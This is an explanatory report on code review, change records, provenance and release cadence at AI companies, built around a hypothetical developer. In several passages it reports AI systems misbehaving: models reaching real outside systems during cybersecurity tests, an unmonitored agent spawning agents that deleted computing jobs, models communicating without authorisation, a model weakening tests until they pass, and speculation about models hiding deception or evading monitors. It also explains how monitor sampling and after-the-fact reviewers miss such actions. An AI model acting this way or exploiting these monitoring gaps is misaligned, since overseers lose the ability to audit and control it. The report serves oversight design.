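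A reversal rate also counts every fault equally. A misplaced button and a safety filter that no longer blocks requests for help with a poison each add one reversal, and only if someone reverses the change that caused them. For an AI company, the second kind of fault matters far more, but it is rare enough that twice as many might not noticeably change the overall rate. To detect such an increase, a company would have to count reversals and incidents separately for the parts of the system that affect safety.

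### Agent-written changes on public GitHub

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular open-source projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review. Among those with one, AI tools alone had reviewed 59 percent, people alone 10 percent, and both 31 percent.

The same researchers also looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, and found that human reviewers took part at nearly the same rate for each. Their counts imply that a person helped review about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the human ones, while 29 percent of the agents' changes and 35 percent of the human ones had no review at all. Much of the 61 percent therefore seems to reflect projects that review few changes of any kind. In the projects with both, 26 percent of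 people's review comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, against 2 percent on human changes.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent, by early 2026. Human review was therefore increasing in these public projects while it declined at the company He and colleagues studied. This may be because volunteers who maintain a public project have good reason to distrust a stranger's agent, whereas the company's engineers had a target to meet, but neither group of researchers tested that explanation.

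Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the developer who started the agent was the only person who examined the change. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes look better reviewed than human ones if this developer counts as a reviewer, but worse if the developer counts as the author. A two-person rule should count the developer as the author, because an attacker who controls the developer's account controls both the agent and the approval.

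Other researchers have used merging as a measure of quality, which is risky. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45 percent of agents' pull requests that had comments only from review tools and 68 percent of those with comments only from people. They also sorted the tools' comments on 98 abandoned pull requests by keyword, and in 60 percent of these pull requests fewer than a third of the comments dealt with a substantial problem. They infer that noisy automated review contributes to abandonment. That may be true, but it is equally plausible that nobody on the project cared about those changes, which would explain why no person commented on them and why they weren't merged.

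Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, show that a merge or rejection reveals little on its own. They read 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of the 353 that projects rejected, only 36 percent had clearly failed on technical grounds. Projects closed another 31 percent for reasons such as duplicating other work, and the rest without any visible reason. Of the 364 that projects merged, 79 percent showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made a correction. Some of these doubtless needed none, but the record doesn't distinguish a careful review that found no problems from no review at all.

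A more direct measure is whether merged changes were later found to contain bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or somewhat less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. This is evidence that agent-written code isn't unusually faulty, but developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks. The data also end in November 2025, so bugs that are slow to surface had little time to appear.

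Companies that sell review tools report more favorable numbers, but these are marketing claims. Chowdhury and colleagues quote a 2025 report from Qodo, one of these vendors, in which 80 percent of pull requests received no human comment when AI review was switched on. Another vendor, Greptile, claims that 82 percent of developers use AI review tools daily or weekly. Qodo's figure does not mean that 80 percent of changes needed no human reader, because reviewers can approve a change without commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment even before AI review took over.

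### Colleagues or an approval board

Some companies send changes to a body outside the team, often called a change advisory board. Its members, typically managers and operations staff, meet at set times to approve or refuse changes before release. This helps oversight because the approvers don't share the team's deadline, can see clashes between teams, and keep minutes of who allowed what. A colleague on the team knows the code much better but may be reluctant to delay a friend's work.

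DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google, has surveyed thousands of technology workers about such practices. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim report from those surveys that approval by an outside body was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. They recommend review by colleagues, backed by automated checks.

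The finding is a correlation between survey answers. A bank with old, fragile systems may set up a board because its releases keep failing, which would make the board look worse than it is. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and these estimates would barely reflect the rare disasters that boards exist partly to prevent. He and colleagues add that DORA's measures assume that people write the code.

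A board cannot review everyday changes at the pace coding agents produce them. Wexcombe produces 2,000 changes in a five-day week, so a board that met for two hours a week would have 3.6 seconds for each. In the same two hours, it could spend half an hour on each of four proposals, such as a new rule for who may change the safety filter. Boards make more sense for decisions like these, which are few, hard to undo, and require more than knowledge of one team's code.

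### Sorting changes by risk

Human reviewers won't have enough attention for every change, so a company needs a rule for allocating it. One possible rule sorts changes by author. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done something like this after a series of outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on that report, an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every change they made with AI.

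An Amazon spokesperson told Tom's Hardware (*In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*) that the meeting was a regular weekly operations review and would look at the website's availability "as part of normal business". This disputes the impression of an emergency but neither confirms nor denies the approval rule. Amazon attributed a six-hour failure of its shopping site to a faulty code deployment, without saying that AI had written the code. The two articles aren't independent evidence of the briefing or the rule, since both rely on the Financial Times for them. Outsiders therefore can't establish how much of the trouble AI caused or how broadly the rule applied.

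If the press account is right, the rule makes some sense, because experienced engineers are more likely to see what a change could break. But it would become less useful for choosing which changes need senior review as AI use grows. Once AI has a hand in 90 percent of changes, as at the company in He and colleagues' study, the rule would cover nearly all of them. Applied to all of Wexcombe's engineers, it would require 360 senior reviews a day. A company can also reduce the review load by changing what it rewards. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that Amazon has since revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. Engineers may then submit fewer changes just to show that they use AI.

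Reviewers seem to care less about who wrote a change than about whether they can check it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Respondents were willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, had a reason that fitted the project, and came with evidence beyond passing the automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do the work that the author skipped. These are stated preferences, and tired reviewers may behave differently, but a company can easily turn them into entry requirements by having software return any change that lacks a named owner.

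The risk of an accepted change depends mainly on how much harm a fault could do and how hard it would be to notice and undo. Size is a poor measure of this risk, because a single altered number can switch off a safety filter while a thousand lines of new documentation can do little damage. Size still matters for review, since Yang and colleagues found that agents miss more in large and mixed changes. They recommend putting more human and automated effort into complex pull requests. Their results on bug fixes also suggest that not every small fix should be treated as safe.

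Wexcombe has reviewers for 250 human reviews a day. It might divide its 400 daily changes as follows:

| Changes a day | Examples | Review before merging | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Documentation, internal dashboards, wording of menus | Tests and automated review | 0 |
| 150 | Ordinary application code | The same, plus one colleague | 150 |
| 50 | Safety filter, system prompt, access rules, training code | The same, plus a named owner and a second reader | 100 |

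The program that sorts the changes also belongs in the bottom row, because anyone who can edit it can move the safety filter into the top row, where changes merge without a person reading them. The program should sort changes by the files and settings they touch, not by the author's description, because Yang and colleagues saw review agents accept misleading descriptions and comments.

### Working through the queue

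Suppose first that Wexcombe doesn't sort its changes and requires one human review for each. It receives 400 changes a day and reviews 250, so the backlog grows by 150 a day. After four working weeks, 3,000 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 working days if reviewers take them in order. By then colleagues have merged thousands of other changes, and many of the waiting ones no longer fit the code around them. Under that pressure, reviewers will probably approve more changes without comment, as reviewers at He and colleagues' company did.

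If the 200 lowest-risk changes each day go to automated review instead, people receive 200 changes a day and can review 250, so the backlog stops growing. Sorting the 3,000 waiting changes by the same rule leaves 1,500 for people, who can clear them in 30 working days by using their spare capacity of 50 reviews a day.

The price is the faults that the automated reviewer lets through. Assume that one change in 100 is faulty and that the reviewer catches a third of the faults, in line with Anthropic's figure:

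- Faulty changes among the 200: 200 × 0.01 = 2 a day.
- Caught: 2 × 1/3, or about 0.7 a day.
- Merged: 2 × 2/3, or about 1.3 a day, which is roughly 7 a week and 350 a year.

Human reviewers would have missed some of these faults too. If they caught half, one a day would have merged anyway, and switching to machine review adds about 87 a year. Nobody knows what share human reviewers actually catch, and hurried ones might well catch fewer than the machine. The assumptions about the machine may also be too pessimistic. Anthropic's figure of one third refers to bugs that had already escaped other checks, and the lowest-risk changes probably contain fewer faults than average. If the machine caught 64.2 percent, as Opus 5 did with escaped bugs in open-source projects, about 0.7 faults would merge each day.

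Most of these faults would be misspelt menus and broken dashboards. Sorting errors are more worrying. If one in 100 of the changes that the sorting program labels low-risk is mislabelled, two changes a day merge without the human review they should have had. At the same fault and catch rates, a fault in something important gets through about once every 75 working days, or three to four times a year. Wexcombe would be wise to put more work into sorting changes correctly than into catching the few remaining minor faults.

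Once the backlog is gone, the company must also decide how to use its 50 spare reviews. The table above assigns all of them to second readers for the riskiest changes, which leaves no slack when several reviewers are ill or a busy day brings 450 changes. Reviewers could instead read a random 50 of the 200 automatically approved changes the day after they merge. Over a quarter of 65 working days, those samples would contain about 22 escaped faults if the automated reviewer catches a third of faults, and about 11 if it catches two-thirds. If the readers spot most of them, that difference is large enough for Wexcombe to estimate its own catch rate and use it in place of Anthropic's.

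## Recording each change and who answers for it

Some faulty changes will get past every reviewer, so a company has to be able to find out later what changed, when it took effect and who allowed it. Git, the program most developers use to store code, keeps the date, stated author and exact lines of every change. That was nearly enough when people typed the code and the code alone determined what a product did. But an AI product's behaviour also depends on weights, prompts, settings and filters, and the author of a change may be an agent that one person started and that merges its work under a policy somebody else wrote.

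### What a usable record holds

Suppose an agent at Wexcombe changes the safety filter so that it stops blocking ordinary questions about medicines. A usable record of that change would contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A coding agent, with its model version and instructions | Find other changes by the same model |
| Task setter | An engineer on the filter team | Ask what she wanted the agent to do |
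| Reason | Forty complaints about blocked questions on painkillers | Separate intended effects from side effects |
| Reviewers | A named owner and a second reader, with the exact version each approved | Spot edits made after approval |
| Test results | All 500 dangerous requests blocked, and 3 of 200 harmless ones | See what nobody tested |
| Time in use | From 14:10 on Tuesday | List the conversations it affected |

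The model version matters because an agent can keep its name while the company replaces the model behind it. If engineers later discover that one model tended to weaken tests until they passed, they will want to find everything it wrote.

The company also needs to know what was running at any moment, which a list of changes doesn't directly show. Wexcombe's servers could attach five identifiers to each conversation, for the application code, weights, prompt, filter and settings. Each identifier would be a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file does. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so recording five for each of a million conversations a day would take only about 160 megabytes of storage a day. The hashes are only useful, though, if the company also keeps the files they came from.

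### Signed builds and provenance

An attacker who controls the build system, which turns merged code into a program, can add something that never appeared in a pull request. Companies guard against this with provenance, a statement of which source code, build system and steps produced a program.

The usual framework is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, which Google engineers proposed in 2021 and an industry foundation now maintains. It sets three levels for builds:

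- At level 1, the build process produces a provenance statement. This helps with honest mistakes, but anyone could forge the statement.
- At level 2, a hosted build service, as opposed to an engineer's laptop, runs the build and adds a digital signature. If someone edits the statement later, the signature no longer matches.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps, so that a person who can edit those steps still can't forge the statement.

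The deployment system can then refuse any program that lacks a valid signature or an approved source version. This stops an engineer from secretly installing a private build, but a signed release can still contain mistakes. The release that accidentally published Claude Code's source would have passed this check, because Anthropic's own release process put the file that exposed the source in the package.

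Provenance is harder to verify for model weights than for ordinary software. With some care, a second party can rebuild a program from the same source and compare fingerprints. Repeating a large training run is very expensive and generally produces slightly different weights, so outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what went in, and the developer can be wrong. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several model generations "without anyone noticing". A signed list of training files would have recorded the contents accurately, but someone would still have had to check it to find the error.

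### Tracing one harmful answer

On a Friday, a parent complains that Wexcombe's chatbot recommended a dangerously large dose of a painkiller for a child. An investigator with good records can proceed as follows:

1. She finds the conversation and copies its five identifiers.
2. She replays it 100 times on exactly those versions. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers vary, and 30 of them contain the wrong dose.
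3. She replays it on the previous Friday's versions, and the fault disappears.
4. She puts back one old component at a time. The fault disappears only with the old application code, which clears the weights, prompt, filter and settings.
5. Engineers made 750 changes to that code during the week. She tests the version halfway through, keeps the half in which the fault first appears, and repeats. Ten rounds are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

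In each round she must decide whether a version is faulty. A version that fails 30 percent of the time has a 0.7¹³ chance, just under 1 percent, of passing 13 replays in a row, so 13 clean replays are fairly good evidence that the fault is absent. The whole search takes at most 130 replays. If the fault appeared in only one replay in 1,000, she would need about 4,600 replays per round and 46,000 in all, which is still manageable for a company that handles a million conversations a day.

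Her search ends at a change that shortens long conversations to save money. The change had removed the message in which the parent gave the child's weight. The record names the agent, the person who set the task and the colleague who approved it, and she can use the identifiers to find other users who had long conversations on the faulty version.

An unrecorded change would ruin this procedure. If someone had altered a setting by hand and later put it back, the replays in step 2 might all be fine, and she could spend days searching code that had nothing to do with the problem. She also can't replay conversations that the company has deleted.

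### The two changes to Grok's prompt

Changes to prompts should be recorded like changes to code, as two incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed. In February, users of X noticed a new line in the publicly readable system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok. It told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

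Babuschkin also said that the system was "working as it should". Open prompts did let strangers find the exact line at fault. But by his own account, one employee changed the instructions behind a public product without anyone's agreement, and a company can't rely on its culture to prevent that.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary and another about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea. Grok denied it, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is no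 substitute for a record of them.

xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. This time a review process existed, and the person who made the change had circumvented it. xAI gave the time of the change, so it evidently had some record, but it didn't name the person, explain how they had got round the review or say what happened to them. It promised three remedies:

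- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

The second remedy addresses the cause most directly. Publication helps if the live system can load only the published file. If an employee can edit the live prompt directly, as someone apparently did in May, the public copy would not show the change that made the chatbot malfunction.

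Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a public prompt repository is current. If a file hasn't changed for two months, the prompt may have stayed the same or the company may have stopped publishing. Companies normally publish a template, with gaps that software fills in for each conversation with text such as the date, the user's preferences or search results. Readers can't see that added text, the settings, the filters or the weights, or tell which users receive a different version. A company could let an auditor compare the published file's fingerprint with those attached to real conversations, which would at least confirm that the templates match.

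### Who answers for an agent's work

An AI agent can't lose its job or explain itself to a court, so a person has to answer for what it does. Open-source projects have started by labeling contributions made with AI tools. The Linux kernel project and LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, both ask for an "Assisted-by" tag, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without a person's approval.

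A label shows that a machine helped with a change, but a company also needs to decide who answers for what. At Wexcombe, the person who set the task might answer for giving the agent a sensible job and suitable limits, and each reviewer for the version they approved. When a change merges without human approval, the owner of the rule that allowed it should answer for it. Otherwise nobody has a reason to revisit the rule when it starts letting bad changes through.

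That last person is often missing from AI companies' public documents, according to Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied an imaginary AI developer, based on public material, whose engineers use a coding agent that can write to the company's codebase. The developer has the usual safeguards, including logs, automated monitoring, human review and restricted environments for at least some agents. The researchers asked whether people could still lose the ability to limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They used three methods designed for complex systems in which accidents can happen even when no single part has failed.

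With Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts read the plan for a system and look for missing pieces. Carlucci and colleagues wrote such a plan from developers' safety frameworks, related reports and existing law, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. In this plan, no named person or team was responsible for keeping access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. One named role could widen a model's deployment before an audit was complete, but none could narrow it. Real companies may well assign these duties internally, but outsiders can't check. California law already requires the catastrophic risk assessments.

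In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts diagram who controls whom, then ask how each command could cause harm, including by coming too late. In one scenario, the safety team orders an agent to stop after it has done the damage, because the warning sat in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, but its verdict arrives around 30 minutes later. At Wexcombe, which merges 400 changes in an eight-hour day, 25 more changes would merge in that time.

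The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with ordinary variation in how people and machines work. It produced four patterns:

- Controls drift together. Exceptions to the access rules pile up, someone removes alerts that never find anything, and reviewers get more to read. Each step seems reasonable, but they all weaken oversight.
- A new model leaves its monitor behind. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitor still has settings that suited the old model.
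- The agent's work becomes the standard. As it writes more of the code, tests and documentation, its blind spots become part of what reviewers regard as normal.
- The agent's explanation anchors the reviewer. A person who reads first what a change is meant to do tends to confirm that intention instead of examining the code afresh.

These are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data, so they worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, and they used language models to suggest some of the patterns. They say that other analysts might produce a different list, and they don't rank the dangers by likelihood. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

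The anchoring pattern has some support elsewhere, since Yang and colleagues saw AI reviewers accept misleading descriptions. For its riskiest changes, Wexcombe could have reviewers read the code and note what it does before they open the agent's explanation. To address the lagging monitor, it could record which model each monitor was last tested on and keep a new model away from the codebase until the record shows that every monitor has been tested on it.

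### Logs that nobody reads

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, so evidence of it had been available for about three months before anyone looked.

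The first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using simple signs of internet access to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found nothing else as serious.

In a letter to the company, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs from these tests. Carlucci and colleagues ask much the same question about access policy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a partial explanation: some high-risk tests had live monitoring, but in most cases automated reviewers checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

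A monitor's sampling rate doesn't reveal every way that sampling can fail. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives a rate of 0.2 percent for the kind of traffic involved. A monitor that picks whole test runs at that rate will miss about 998 of every 1,000. If it picks single steps instead, it has about an 86 percent chance of reading at least one step in a 1,000-step run (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). But in a test that asks the model to break into something, a single step may look normal out of context.

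Reading a log is also not enough if the reader draws the wrong conclusion or tells nobody. Casar's letter notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate the matter. At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks. Monitoring software is also subject to the anchoring problem. When Anthropic ran new after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one that most worried the company, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, however, its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.

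A log can also be empty because nothing is reaching it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting turned off both certain safety filters for contractors who rated the model's answers and the record of what those filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had this access. Anthropic still had the raw conversations and later searched them, finding no clearly concerning misuse. But it wrote that finding this gap made it more likely that similar ones exist.

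Wexcombe could guard against this by keeping the log separate from the filter and testing both. Every hour, a program would send a few requests that the filter should block and raise an alarm if they didn't appear in the log. This would expose such a gap within an hour, if the program tested every route to the model. Anthropic had left the contractors' route out of its previous risk report, so it might have left it out of such a test too.

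The August risk report also describes an agent that an employee started outside the monitoring system. It launched more agents, which were discovered only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but according to ai.rud.is, the company can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

People noticed both of Grok's bad prompts because the prompt or its effects were public. Few outsiders see how a model behaves in tests or internal work, so the company has to assign and pay somebody to check.

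### If review moves into conversations with agents

Pull requests have served as the main record of who proposed a change, who approved it and why. Some developers now want to replace them. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents, published between October 2025 and October 2026, in which companies, maintainers and other developers discuss the strain that agents put on pull requests. Of the 44 that took a position, 11 favored replacing pull requests. Only one company, Zed, which makes a code editor, reported using a replacement.

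Zed's tool, Delta, keeps the work inside conversations with agents. A reviewer opens a side conversation, asks the agent to explain or revise the change, and leaves comments that stay attached to the code as it changes. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and 33 people had committed 570 changes to it by mid-September 2026. Another company, Entire, keeps the existing system but saves the prompts, the full transcript and the agent's actions with each change.

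Such conversations can preserve more of the reasoning than a pull request does. An investigator could see that the engineer asked for shorter conversations to save money and never mentioned medical questions. The approval may be harder to find than in a pull request, where a named person approves a proposed change. A reviewer who asks for three revisions during a long conversation becomes partly an author, and her "looks good" may refer to the second version when the third was merged. She is also probably less independent after spending an hour with the agent's account of its own work.

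The records may also be harder for others to obtain. Zed hosts Delta's conversations itself, outside GitHub. Treude and Baltes warn that researchers who count comments on pull requests will classify changes reviewed elsewhere as unreviewed, and that projects without pull requests will be missing from their data. A company's own auditors could make the same mistake. Wexcombe could avoid it by refusing to merge any change without a short permanent entry that records who set the task, who approved the change and the fingerprint of the approved version, wherever the discussion took place.

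Nobody yet knows whether full transcripts help reviewers. Of the documents that Treude and Baltes examined, 22 contained complaints that the history behind agents' code was being lost, but none included a test of whether keeping it helps people find more faults. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers will review the changed code alone, with the original prompt, with a short explanation, or with the whole session. If explanations anchor reviewers as strongly as Carlucci and colleagues suspect, the group that sees only the code may find the most faults.

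## Choosing between frequent small releases and occasional large ones

After approving and recording a change, a company can put it into use at once or hold it for a larger release. Many software engineers prefer frequent small releases, mainly because faults in them are easier to find and undo. AI developers have extended this idea to argue for releasing models early and often, but that argument is much more open to dispute.

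### One hundred changes, together or one at a time

Suppose Wexcombe has 100 changes ready, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that would spoil a release. If the company releases them together, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the release has a 63 percent chance of failing. Engineers then have to search 100 changes for the fault, or 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2) if it comes from a conflict between two changes. In about 42 percent of failed releases, more than one change is faulty, so repairing the first one they find doesn't fix the release.

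Releasing the changes one at a time produces the same expected number of faults, one per hundred changes. But when something fails, engineers can immediately suspect the change they just released. They can withdraw it and leave the others running, whereas withdrawing the large release would also remove all the good changes.

Engineers can find a single faulty change among 100 in a large release in at most seven rounds by repeatedly halving the list of possible changes. But this works only if they can reproduce the fault, and until they finish, users either have the fault or, if the release is withdrawn, none of its improvements.

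Engineers can trace a fault to a single change only if they also notice the fault quickly. Wexcombe merges about 50 changes an hour. If each is released separately and a fault takes an hour to notice, engineers have about 50 changes to check. If it takes a full working day, they have about 400. Once releases come faster than the company can detect faults, releasing more often helps little. Gene Kim, who co-wrote *Accelerate*, similarly argues in his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that when AI speeds up development, the people controlling it need faster feedback.

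Less frequent releases have the opposite problem. If Wexcombe released once a month, each release would contain about 8,000 changes and, at the same fault rate, about 80 faults, so the company would almost never have a clean release.

### Speed and stability in DORA's surveys

Kim recalls that companies used to deploy software about once a year because deployments often involved hundreds of risky manual steps. In 2013, the research that later became DORA's suggested that reliability required smaller and far more frequent deployments.

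DORA now measures throughput and instability. Throughput covers how quickly a change reaches users, how often a team deploys, and how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment. Instability covers the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that the team makes only because of an incident.

In mid-2025 DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers and sorted them into seven groups by these measures and others, such as burnout and product quality. Two groups, together about 40 percent of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability. DORA concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth".

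The groups show that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a slow team would become more stable by releasing more often. Good automated tests could make a team both fast and stable, and fragile systems may lead to infrequent releases, just as they may lead to approval boards. Another 15 percent of respondents belonged to teams that released slowly and had stable systems, good products and little burnout. DORA cites a further group of 7 percent as evidence that speed without stability is dangerous, but elsewhere it describes the same group as both slow and unstable.

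DORA's definitions also favour its conclusion. Its *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) defines high performance as high throughput with low instability, so the best performers have both by definition. Very frequent releases were still unusual among the people surveyed in 2025. About 16 percent said their teams deployed several times a day, while 55 percent said theirs deployed less than once a week.

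In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent less throughput and 7.2 percent more instability. In its 2025 results, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. These results compare people who are otherwise similar, and DORA cautions that they don't establish causation.

DORA found no sign that instability did less damage where people used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument that the extra instability is acceptable because teams using AI can repair faults so quickly that users hardly suffer.

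Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. That suggests stability may catch up. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that the sample calculation in DORA's later financial model assumes the share of failed changes rises from 5 to 6 percent after a company adopts AI, with a loss of $344,000 from downtime. This assumption isn't evidence that failures actually increased.

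DORA suspects that AI adds to instability partly because it produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review. Its survey measured batch size by the lines of code in a person's latest change, the number of changes in a release and the time needed to finish a task. On teams with small batches, AI use was associated with a bigger gain in product performance and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in how effective people felt. If larger batches add to instability, working in small batches should weaken the link between AI and instability, but DORA doesn't report that it did.

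The survey is also a poor guide to coding agents. When DORA ran it, 61 percent of respondents said they never used AI in a mode where it works largely unsupervised. Google Cloud, which runs DORA, also sells software development tools, but the finding on instability does little to help it sell them.

### Much more code, few more releases

If AI makes code easier to write but not to release, releases will grow larger unless a company works to keep them small. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best measure of this gap in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread, and compared how their output changed.

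For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the combined effects were as follows:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Dividing 2.8 by 1.3 suggests that an average release now contains a little over twice as many commits as it would without AI. This estimate is rough because some commits go to projects that never issue a release. A release on GitHub is also a numbered version with notes, and a company that runs a web service can deploy repeatedly without issuing one. Demirer and colleagues point out that their data leave out most business and internal software, so the ratio may be quite different at an AI company.

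Their explanation is that human work limits the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so more code is a poor substitute for people who review and release it. In a simple version of their model with equal weights, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the supply of code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by about 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent unless human effort also grew.

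This means buying more coding agents won't by itself make Wexcombe's releases more frequent. The company also has to speed up testing, approval and deployment. It could automate more of that work, but that would replace the human checks that slowed the releases down, and the company would have to decide whether it could do without them.

Automation probably encouraged frequent releases before AI did. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that software packages created after ChatGPT appeared averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for packages created in 2014. But the average had already reached ten by 2019, before modern AI coding tools, and the article suggests that automated testing services may explain the rise as well as AI does.

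More releases also don't guarantee that users benefit. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common in three of four large app marketplaces, with little change in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

### Learning from weaker models first

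The argument for releasing AI models in small steps is more about gaining experience than finding a faulty change. OpenAI's approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, learn from how people use it and improve the safety measures before the next release. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes a 2025 safety post in which OpenAI presented progress towards artificial general intelligence as continuous. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person.

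If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a company that releases a model every month would give users one that can handle tasks about 19 percent longer than the last, while a company that waits a year would give them one that can handle tasks eight times as long. With monthly releases, schools, security teams and regulators would have much less to adjust to each time, and a safety measure that worked on the previous model would be more likely to work on the next.

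*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on why researchers disagree about AI safety, explains why gradual progress might help. If abilities grow continuously, there must be systems between the weak ones and the dangerous ones. Some of these might try to deceive people but be bad at it. A developer that regularly tested for deception during training would see the problem grow, and could slow or stop training before the model became good enough to hide it. Researchers could also try out safety methods on these systems, and perhaps use well-behaved ones to help control their successors, which would give them several chances to get safety right.

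The essay doesn't claim that gradual progress is safe. Even if every system did what its users wanted, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood. Commenters questioned whether a very steep rise differs in practice from a sudden jump. One imagined a model that goes from the level of a small child to far above human level in 24 hours. The author replied that a developer with fast enough monitoring could halt training partway. Another commenter objected that a model might pretend to have stopped improving.

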